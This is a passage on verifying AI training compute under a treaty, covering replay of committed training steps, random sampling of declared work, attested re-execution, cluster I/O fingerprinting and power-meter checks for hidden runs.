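Repeating an entire training run would be very expensive, and a mismatch wouldn't prove that the developer had misreported the run. Training begins from random numbers, and *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs with different starting numbers produce different but equally valid models. But if the developer has committed in advance to a starting point and to the order of the data, anyone can repeat a few steps and get almost the same result. Small differences remain because computers don't all round numbers in the same way.

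Recent work mostly deals with the slight differences between honest runs on different kinds of chips. *OVIG* (2026) accepts these differences and checks whether a run stayed within what the declared procedure allows. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the work into blocks and repeats some of them inside a protected part of a processor. It checks that nobody has altered the records and that the repeated results match the originals within a tolerance. Several processors can share the checking, so checking doesn't have to slow down as the run gets larger.

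Inspectors wouldn't need to repeat much of the declared work. In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 H100s, a forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP run takes up 2.9% of the chip-hours. Suppose the operator hides the run by declaring other work that never took place. If any false stretch fails the test, repeating about 100 randomly chosen stretches gives a 95% chance of hitting at least one. Inspectors would also have to time the work they repeat, to confirm that it needs as many chip-hours as the operator claimed.

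These methods are still some way from ready for a treaty. *OVIG* and *Trusting What You Cannot See* address a commercial problem, in which a customer pays another company to train or run a model and wants to know that the company did the work properly. A treaty verifier worries instead that the operator did the declared work and something else as well. Repeating the declared work can't reveal an undeclared run, so the verifier needs an independent record of everything the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one, based on the data that goes into and out of a cluster. It doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which rival governments may never agree on. But it provides only raw evidence, and other methods would have to establish whether the work complied with the rules. Ansari lists cryptographic proof of training among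 the mechanisms that treaty verification needs most and that are the least mature.

Until such a record exists, a power meter could serve part of the same purpose. If an operator declares that its chips were idle, inspectors have no work to repeat, but the meter will show whether the chips were drawing power. Inspectors can also use the readings to choose which hours to check first. The draft treaty would allow monitored training below 10²⁴ FLOP, so the readings at many honest sites would show the rhythm of training. Inspectors could repeat parts of the declared runs from the hours they chose and check whether those runs explain the electricity the site used.
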